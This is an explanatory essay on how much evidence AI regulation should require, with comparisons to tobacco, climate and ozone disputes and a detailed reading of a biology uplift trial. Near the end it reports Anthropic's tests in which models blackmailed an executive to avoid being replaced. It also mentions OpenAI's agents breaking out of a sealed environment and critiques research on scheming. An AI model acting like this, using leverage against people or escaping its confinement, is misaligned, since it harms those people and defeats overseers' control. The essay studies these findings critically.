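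Casado also lists false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far stronger models for years with little effect on security threats. Before the 2024 US election, commentators feared that deepfakes would skew the result, but Casado knew of no meaningful example. These cases count against the people who made the predictions, but they are weaker evidence about later models, since a danger that requires great capability will be absent until some model has it. His statement in the same December 2024 essay that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" is less convincing now.

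At a Fortune event (2024), Casado acknowledged that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and said he should have been one voice in the debate over California's bill instead of driving that debate.

He fears first that regulation would delay AI's benefits. He credits AI with cars that drive more safely than people and programs that diagnose better than doctors, so a rule that delays the next such product could lead to deaths. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from his firm, a16z, the speakers argue that uncertainty about future rules already discourages companies from releasing open models and pushes researchers towards Chinese ones. They also expect rules to favour established companies, which can afford lawyers, over startups, a mild form of the worry about regulatory capture. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those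 companies' staff will have the deep access that safety research needs.

Rules may also target the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticizes policymakers for treating AI as one object, although a danger may arise in the model, in a product built on it or in how someone uses that product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of hiring or insurance "high-risk", which covers both software that decides whom to hire and software that only turns a scanned form into text. Casado's firm would regulate how people use AI but not its development. But a rule on customers' use would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI itself controlled.

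These costs are also forecasts. Casado's essay has no estimate of the benefits any particular rule would destroy, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when policy restricts access to AI. A legislator who rejects forecasts of catastrophe for lack of data should be equally wary of precise-sounding claims about lost innovation.

### The academics' proposals of 2024 and 2025

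Casado cited a group of leading academics in support of his position, but they had asked for more than he did. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* five days before Newsom's veto. Besides a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, they called for research on marginal risk, better ways to detect harm after release, and defences against the risks that researchers identify. They also wanted more transparency from developers, but mostly as a subject for further study. For example, they wrote that a registry of capable models "might improve transparency".

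The most useful idea in the 2024 proposal was a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses before anyone knows which findings will appear. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help amateurs build weapons could still agree on what to do if it does. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" safety researchers had already proposed, under which a developer must have certain protections in place once a model shows a certain ability. Transformer also suggested testing the sincerity of people who demand evidence before regulation by asking them what evidence would change their mind. The test is fair, and the 2024 proposal only partly passes it, because it called for help writing the blueprint but contained no entries. Casper and colleagues found the proposal's milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. One was a classification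 of AI risks, although a large one already existed.

All seventeen authors wrote about the subject again in *Science* in July 2025, with three new co-authors. They now recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to tell governments and the public more about their safety practices. They also asked for incentives to test models before release, systems for reporting harms afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They did not repeat their 2024 demand for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy. They acknowledged that interested parties have sometimes used the call for evidence to justify inaction, and argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it.

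The second article, in *Science*, also discloses much more about its authors' interests, including Fei-Fei Li's ties to World Labs and Ion Stoica's to Databricks and Anyscale. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 proposal had left out the company ties of five people: Meta's vice-president for AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers could not learn from the first version that some of those advising caution about regulation might have to comply with it. The omission was a failing, but it has no bearing on whether marginal risk is the right thing to measure.

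### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build or release. But they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they must document or report, because governments could learn more about AI from those documents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Under the rule for missing evidence, process regulation raises d, the chance that a real danger would have shown up by now, so a lack of evidence of harm would be a stronger sign of safety than it is today.

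They do not expect companies to volunteer this information, because a record of a danger can become evidence in a lawsuit. They quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later sway a jury. Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose the facts that make it look good.

They propose fifteen measures, none of which depends on which risks a government believes in:

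- Institutions: a government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- Documentation: nine duties on developers. They would register their most advanced systems, describe each one's scale and intended behaviour, and report their own risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks and monitoring after release. They would also document their security, their computing resources and any procedures for shutting a system down.
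- Accountability: authorities would see the full documents and the public a redacted version, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies.
- Risk-mitigation practices: labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

They then checked how many of these seven jurisdictions had adopted. The table counts their ratings, which date from February 2025.

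| Jurisdiction | In place | Partial or only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Nobody had given courts the power to compare documents. Even then, the count overstated what two countries had done. It treats Brazil's AI bill as law, although only the Senate had passed it, and includes Canadian proposals from a bill that had lapsed in January 2025. The count is now also out of date, and its US column covers only federal policy, so it would not include California's SB 53.

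A rating of "in place" also means only that a rule exists. The EU gets full marks for incident reporting, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), finds key limitations in the reporting duty after the attack by OpenAI's agents. It warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. These limitations are a reason to draft the duty better. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", and the institute wants mandatory reporting with powers to investigate.

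### The price of reporting

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their measures are too burdensome by arguing that documentation requirements are far less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. They call the risk that a registration requirement would cover a few companies by mistake "practically negligible".

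That is convincing for registration, which amounts to filling in a form, but much less so for the rest. Their answer contains no cost estimates. The comparison with voluntary promises also assumes that companies keep them, but Transformer cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a reason to make promises binding. If companies have been falling short of their promises, complying will cost more than what they do now. The cost to the largest developers is also weak evidence of the cost to a smaller company that has never hired an outside assessor. A threshold based on spending or computing power would spare most small firms, but Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence behind the thresholds in use in 2024, and Casper and colleagues call such measures poor proxies for risk.

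Under the proposal, documentation is supposed to change behaviour because courts and the public will see it, and a company that looks careless beside its rivals may lose a lawsuit. A duty that works by exposing companies to liability imposes more than paperwork. It may be justified, but its defenders should count the lawsuits, and the caution they induce, among its drawbacks.

The other objection is that reporting leads to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues concede that regulations tend to grow, but reply that documents would lead to stricter rules only if their contents persuaded policymakers. They add that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about what it consumes. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that serious overreach would also require lawmakers to pass new substantive rules, which is a separate decision.

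Both replies rely on lawmakers responding sensibly to what they learn. Elsewhere in the same paper, Casper and colleagues describe how companies and researchers' habits distort evidence, and a legislature can also overreact to one frightening incident report. Hiscott's point does not cover the courts, which could make developers liable under the fifteenfold scheme without any further vote. Opponents, though, would need to show that reporting duties usually grow into bans, not just that they can. California moved the other way when it replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with the lighter SB 53, although one state is weak evidence.

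By 2025, much of the disagreement about process regulation had ended. The article in *Science* called for mandatory disclosure, and Narayanan, who co-wrote it, had separately joined Kapoor in endorsing reporting duties. Casado's firm remained further from this position. The others still disagree about whether a government should restrict a model before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and how quickly it could act once somebody had.

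Transformer worried that if legislators waited for a dangerous capability to appear, passing a law might take another 24 months. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper on preparing for transformative AI, argues that the agencies needed to enforce such a law also take years to build, and proposes building that capacity in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government, but they warn that early rules can lock in categories that the technology soon outgrows. An agency set up around the wrong categories would have the same problem.

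## How earlier industries used demands for proof

Unlike the academics who asked for strong evidence about AI in 2024 and then proposed ways of producing it, American cigarette companies spent forty years asking for strong evidence about smoking while working to keep the answer in doubt. This method is now called manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make a finding look less certain than it is so that governments act later. *Manufacturing uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) describes how makers of other hazardous products used the same method. Historians can follow the tobacco case closely because whistleblowers and lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of the cigarette companies' internal documents public.

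### The tobacco companies' method

On 14 December 1953 the heads of almost all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they saw a crisis because the popular press had begun to report the evidence against smoking. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the public relations man John Hill convinced them it was better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 the companies ran a full-page "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health officials, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry had founded a similar body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director.

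By 1986 the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, had awarded $130 million in grants, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies, explains that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, rejecting proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and seeking studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1978 memo, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that some of its projects helped the industry find witnesses for lawsuits and legislative hearings.

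That memo appears in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency. The chapter also describes a study in which Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the factors they tested, only an author's ties to the tobacco industry were associated with the conclusion that second-hand smoke is harmless. The odds of that conclusion were about 88 times higher for authors with such ties. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 16 to 477), but even its lower end is a very large effect. The methodological quality of the articles made no detectable difference, so readers could not have relied on poor methods to identify the industry's reviews.

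The companies also stressed whatever remained unknown. A 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for cigarette advertisements contains the phrase later writers quote most, "Doubt is our product". The proposal described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a way of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* attributes the document to marketing staff, but calls this an educated guess. The company developed the advertisements and tested them on focus groups.

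The 1969 document proves that there was a plan to create controversy, but not that the people who wrote it were lying, since a companion page calls the link between smoking and cancer a "false conviction". A 1963 memo by the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, is better evidence of what the leadership knew. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes it as showing that top executives knew about the dangers of smoking by then. Another industry document from the 1960s, *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought*, mentions proposals for a saturation campaign to "re-establish the smoking and health controversy", presumably because the industry had noticed that the controversy was dying out.

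Calls for further study gave the companies a reason to wait that sounded responsible. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality* (Glantz, 2026) quotes at length from a 1976 essay by S. J. Green, the head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'". Evidence about large groups showed that smoking made certain diseases more common, but it could not show that cigarettes had made a particular customer ill. Green explained that the companies denied even the general link because conceding it might have weakened their defence against individual lawsuits. He later broke with the company, and Casper and colleagues quote his verdict that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because if a planned study can meet the demand, action is delayed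 only until the results are in.

In the 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for a European rule that would have made officials disregard any study in which exposure less than doubled the risk of a disease. A large European study had found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 16%. The rule would have required officials to ignore an effect of that size however many studies confirmed it, even though a 16% increase across millions of people means many deaths. The European Union did not adopt the rule.

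An essay in the National Association of Scholars' *Facts vs. Passion* defends people who doubted the evidence on second-hand smoke. It correctly notes that the effect is small and takes years to appear, and that researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter. These facts made honest doubt possible, but they are also a reason not to demand proof that only the unethical experiment could provide.

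The industry also gave journalists another side to report. Executives met leading publishers and asked for more "balanced" coverage, according to the LitCharts study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* records that Hill's firm published a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". Such a headline can be accurate but misleading, because non-smokers do get lung cancer, but far less often than smokers.

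Meanwhile, the companies resisted rules. The US Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking was a major contributor to cancer, and Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a warning label (Duke University Libraries, *The Surgeon General, 1960s*). When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began assessing second-hand smoke, Philip Morris used what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy. Landman and Glantz (2009) estimate that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. Some of the industry's objections were valid, and Bero acknowledges that the EPA improved its report in response.

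In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath that the evidence linking cigarettes to cancer and heart disease was inconclusive. This was thirty years after the Surgeon General's report and forty after the Frank Statement. The Council for Tobacco Research operated until a legal settlement dissolved it in 1998. It is hard to say how much of the delay in regulation the industry's campaign caused, since millions of voters smoked and several states depended on tobacco farming. The two-and-a-half-year delay at the EPA is a firmer figure because Landman and Glantz could trace it to particular tactics.

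### Climate change and the ozone layer

David Michaels, who co-wrote *Manufacturing uncertainty*, ran health and safety for the US nuclear weapons complex from 1998 to 2001. Writing for journalists in Nieman Reports, he listed lead, mercury, benzene and several other substances whose makers had paid scientists to dispute the evidence of harm. In his 2007 conference talk *Doubt is their product*, he called the strategy "central to the debate on global warming".

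Some of the same people took part in the tobacco and climate disputes. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows the physicist Frederick Seitz, who directed a research programme for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds and then helped to found an institute that disputed climate science. Another physicist, Fred Singer, questioned the evidence on both warming and second-hand smoke. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. Like Brown & Williamson's staff in 1969, the group set out to change what the public believed about the evidence. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022.

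The ozone dispute ended sooner. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, and the largest, DuPont, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and in 1988 DuPont said it would stop making the gases.

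Oreskes and Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues, observe that in the ozone and climate cases, people looked for damage because it had been predicted. A government that had refused to fund work on unproven risks would have taken longer to find the ozone hole. Unlike the tobacco companies when they demanded proof, DuPont named something that could change its position, and it eventually acted on that promise.

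### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI investors and some developers stand to lose money under new rules, and several have asked governments to wait for better evidence. Technology companies also fund much of the academic research that governments rely on.

Abdalla and Abdalla measured that funding at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They recorded which of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science had received grants or awards from any of fourteen large technology companies. They then widened the count to any financial tie, including a company-funded doctorate or a past internship. They did the same for the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between 2015 and early 2020.

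| Professors | Tie to a technology company | Share of those with known sources | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Direct funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| All | Any financial tie | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |
| AI ethics | Any financial tie | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure is the most striking and the least reliable. One known tie was enough to count a professor as a "yes", but a "no" required information about grants, education and employment, so professors without ties were more likely to be classed as "unknown" and left out of the percentage. With the unknowns included, at least 65% of the AI ethics group had a tie. The companies do not seem to have singled out their likely critics, though. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding sources (58%) had direct funding, the same share as in the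 AI ethics group.

Abdalla and Abdalla think company money can shift research without any plan to influence it, because academics learn which questions attract grants. They do not claim that the companies had such a plan. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after colleagues had dismissed their concern about funding. Their survey shows that academic AI research depended heavily on industry, but it can't show whether technology executives chose projects in order to mislead. The tobacco files showed that tobacco executives had done so, but lawsuits had not produced comparable documents from technology companies when Abdalla and Abdalla wrote.

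The tobacco comparison is weakest on who issues the warnings. No tobacco chief executive of 1994 said publicly that his product might kill large numbers of people, whereas Amodei and other heads of AI companies have warned of grave harm from theirs. Other AI firms and their investors take the opposite view, so parts of the industry could still be manufacturing doubt. A company can also warn about AI in general while disputing the evidence behind a rule that would bind it.

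The evidence also differs. Researchers had compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers by 1964, and climate scientists had temperature records. There is no comparable record for a forecast that AI will escape human control. The ozone case is closer, because the United States restricted spray cans based on a prediction. But chemists could test the predicted reactions in a laboratory and measure CFCs in the air, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how future AI systems will behave. Tobacco is the better comparison for AI harms that have already occurred, such as the July 2026 hack, because a company that denied one would be disputing a finding.

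Expert opinion is also more divided on extinction from AI than it was on smoking. The tobacco companies were disputing a conclusion that the government's own scientific committee had reached. There is no such conclusion about extinction from AI, as the spread of answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament shows. Pointing out that experts disagree about a forecast does not make it look less certain than it is, but an interested party can still misuse that disagreement by presenting an unknown risk as a small one.

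### Similar words in 1965, 1990 and 2024

Casper and colleagues quote three passages about tobacco, climate change and AI, with some telling words blanked out, and ask readers to guess who wrote them. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, Lofgren and her colleagues, writing against SB 1047, said that a precaution might be justified, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

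The three statements are much less alike once their missing subjects are restored. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report, when the positive evidence already existed. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was certain that emissions would warm the planet, but did not expect to detect the effect unequivocally in observations for a decade or more. Singer was therefore right that the evidence was incomplete, but that did not mean governments should wait. Lofgren, unlike the other two, was writing about a harm that had not begun to appear.

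Casper and colleagues also picked the passages because they sound alike, and anyone could assemble a similar set from people who turned out to be right. In 1977 US regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. The diet-food industry campaigned against the ban, and Congress suspended it to allow more research. Scientists later found that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not operate in humans, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. The industry had an interest in the outcome, but it was right to question the evidence.

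The comparison with tobacco shows that calling for more evidence isn't in itself a sign of scientific caution, since tobacco's defenders did so when the evidence already existed. It can't show what a speaker intends, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context". The public health researcher Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for overstating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke on the heart. Siegel reports in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that fellow campaigners then accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from their mailing list.

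## Why the evidence about AI risk is incomplete

Cigarette companies had to work to keep the evidence about smoking in doubt, but evidence about AI would be incomplete even if nobody tried to obscure it. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, whereas evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

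Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and the dilemma alone does not favour one. They warn about both acting early and waiting, so a bill's opponents and its sponsor can both quote them. The choice depends largely on whether waiting would bring better evidence, and for several of the gaps it would not.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know only what developers choose to publish about a model's training data, what went wrong during its development and how it did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but note that secrecy can also hide bad practice.

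*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.7, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop probably overstates the change, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, added new companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six firms. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

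The omissions about testing matter most for claims about risk. Companies tend to publish some results of their risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the evaluations. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is. Waiting will not make this information public, because the developers already have it, so some researchers want process regulation.

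### Harms that are hard to measure

Criminals already use AI to write malicious software, and some kinds of cyberattack have become more frequent. Bengio and colleagues caution that the increase could come from AI or from better detection, and that incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute it with confidence. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing how long a criminal would have taken to write the malicious code without AI, and an investigator may be unable to tell this even with the code in hand.

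Testers often rely instead on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. They concluded that a high score shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but does not show a general ability to reason like a scientist, although some developers have claimed it does. Inferring from a virology exam that a model could help an amateur make a weapon stretches a narrow result in the same way.

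Benchmarks can also miss harms. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

### Harms without precedent

The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

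The equivalent worry about AI is loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities this would take. They also reported that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Neither group can cite a past case. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that agents can break out of a sealed environment, but the company discovered the breakout and could respond to it, so it was far short of a permanent loss of control.

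### Who pays for the research

Unlike climate scientists, who can take their own temperature readings, researchers who study AI products often cannot collect their own data because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, the companies that might face regulation generate and control it. Those companies are also a major source of research funding. Several people who work on AI safety and ethics, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. But companies also have talented researchers and data on how millions of people use their systems, so ignoring their work would make the evidence even less complete.

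The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), depended on this kind of cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from several AI companies helped with the study's design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their plan in advance and kept the people who assessed and analysed the results from knowing who had used AI. These precautions make it hard for a funder to influence the results, but they don't address the questions that no company wants to pay for, which were Abdalla and Abdalla's main worry about technology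 money in universities.

### Models change faster than studies appear

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. For about half of the papers, they could compare the publication date with the release date of the newest model named. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. In randomised trials, the strongest kind of study, the median gap was 21 months.

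The time trials take seems to explain little of this gap. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still in development, the randomised trials were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Medical researchers could therefore close part of the gap by choosing newer models. Research on dangerous capabilities may differ, because developers often test for those before release. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them, but newer models were still available by the time they published, six months after the trial ended.

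### Findings that researchers withhold

Publishing a full account of how AI helps someone make a biological weapon could break national security law and would give instructions to anyone who wanted them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers therefore often test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, that governments classify much of the relevant data, and that testers sometimes withhold results entirely.

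This restraint is sensible, but it makes public argument difficult. Someone who says there is no published evidence of a serious weapons risk may be right, but this shows little, because people who found such evidence might not publish it. Someone who cites secret evidence is asking to be trusted. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The public could see the safeguards but not all the grounds for adding them, and the decision did not mean that the developers had found the danger to be real.

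### The pull towards alarming results

The gaps described so far can hide dangers, but researchers and journalists also have reasons to exaggerate them. A paper reporting that a model deceived its testers is more interesting than one reporting that it behaved well, so scientists have more reason to look for deception, journals have more reason to publish findings of it, and readers have more reason to share them.

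*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to show that apes could learn language. It argues that many claims about scheming rest on anecdotes and that many studies lack a hypothesis or a control condition. If a model misbehaves after a tester tells it to reach a goal at any cost, for example, the tester also needs to know how often it misbehaves without that instruction. The press often reports such findings "with great fanfare". The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it acknowledges that some of the research is good.

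Selective publication can make a few false alarms look like a pattern. Suppose twenty teams test a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team gets a false alarm is 64%. If exactly one does, and only that team publishes, readers see one alarming paper and none of the nineteen reassuring results. The size of this bias in AI research is hard to estimate because unpublished results are difficult to count. Registering a study in advance reduces the bias by making an unexciting result harder to drop.

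### One trial, reported two ways

Each side can find support in the results that Hong and colleagues published. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The main question was how many in each group would complete a core sequence of three tasks.

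| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, later statistical model | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| "Typical" task, later statistical model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference. Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the data from all five tasks. Under this model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task was 85.5%.

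An opponent of regulation can take the first row and report "no uplift", or even that the AI group did worse. A campaigner can take the last row and report that AI makes novices "up to 2.6 times" as likely to succeed. Both would be using real figures from the paper. But failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none, and 2.6 is the top of a range whose bottom, 0.74, would mean that AI cut success by about a quarter. Hong and colleagues find the 2.6 figure reassuring because it suggests that any larger effect is unlikely. Their later model also deserves less weight than a planned test, since they chose it after seeing the results.

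The main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If AI really doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about 5 people in a group of 76 would succeed without AI and about 10 in an equal group with it, but luck alone can shift those counts by several people. If 5 succeeded in the internet group, at least 13 would have to succeed in the AI group for the difference to be significant on the trial's test (a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). Across all possible results, a trial of this size would detect a doubling only about 3 times in 10, or about 4 times in 10 with the less strict test the researchers first planned. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

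The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The work was far harder than they expected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed roughly 280 people in each group.

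In the rule for missing evidence, d is the trial's statistical power, meaning its chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real. If someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled success and that it made no difference, learning only that the result was not significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 42%. The actual counts lower it further, to roughly 25%, because the AI group did slightly worse. The trial is therefore some evidence against a doubling, but far from enough to rule one out.

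Other results favour the AI group. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate comparisons would be, because the same people took the steps in sequence, so a group that started ahead would tend to stay ahead.

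The trial does establish that few novices could complete this work in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed to finish the core sequence, and the data are hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%. Most failed even though the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Bengio and colleagues report that one of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of experts in a test of solving virology laboratory problems. Access to it evidently did not give beginners the same skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

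Those findings apply to beginners with four hours of training in using AI, who worked on separate tasks with equipment the researchers supplied. The trial did not test more skilled people or any model released after August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, since specialised biology models have improved and people are likely to get better at using AI. Until somebody runs a comparable trial with newer models, neither "no uplift" nor "up to 2.6 times" can be taken as an estimate of how much those models help a novice.

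## Disputes over particular findings

Hong and colleagues set the main question of their biology trial in advance and published all the counts. More often, a company announces something alarming about its own models, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe it and what else to ask for. Four such announcements from 2025 and 2026 drew similar replies, although the evidence behind them differed widely.

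### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes experiments on 16 leading models from several developers. In the best-known one, a model instructed to serve American interests managed the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive would replace it later that day with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15.

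Anthropic claimed that current safety training does not reliably prevent such behaviour. It did not claim that the behaviour was common, and it knew of no case outside a test. The Jerusalem Post went further, reporting misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the figure refers to repeated runs of one scenario. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, also went further, saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. But the researchers had given the models the emails, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody until they added to the prompt.

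David Sacks called the study irresponsible on the same channel. He said the researchers had revised the prompt over 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", that they had left the model no other logical move, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. Anthropic does not say how many revisions it made, but its account supports much of the rest of his criticism. The researchers repeatedly changed the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they wrote the emails so that honest alternatives looked hopeless.

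Sacks also said that the model was only following instructions, but the results contradict this. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When they told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs. The prompts also worked on most of the other developers' models, although the researchers had tuned them only on Claude.

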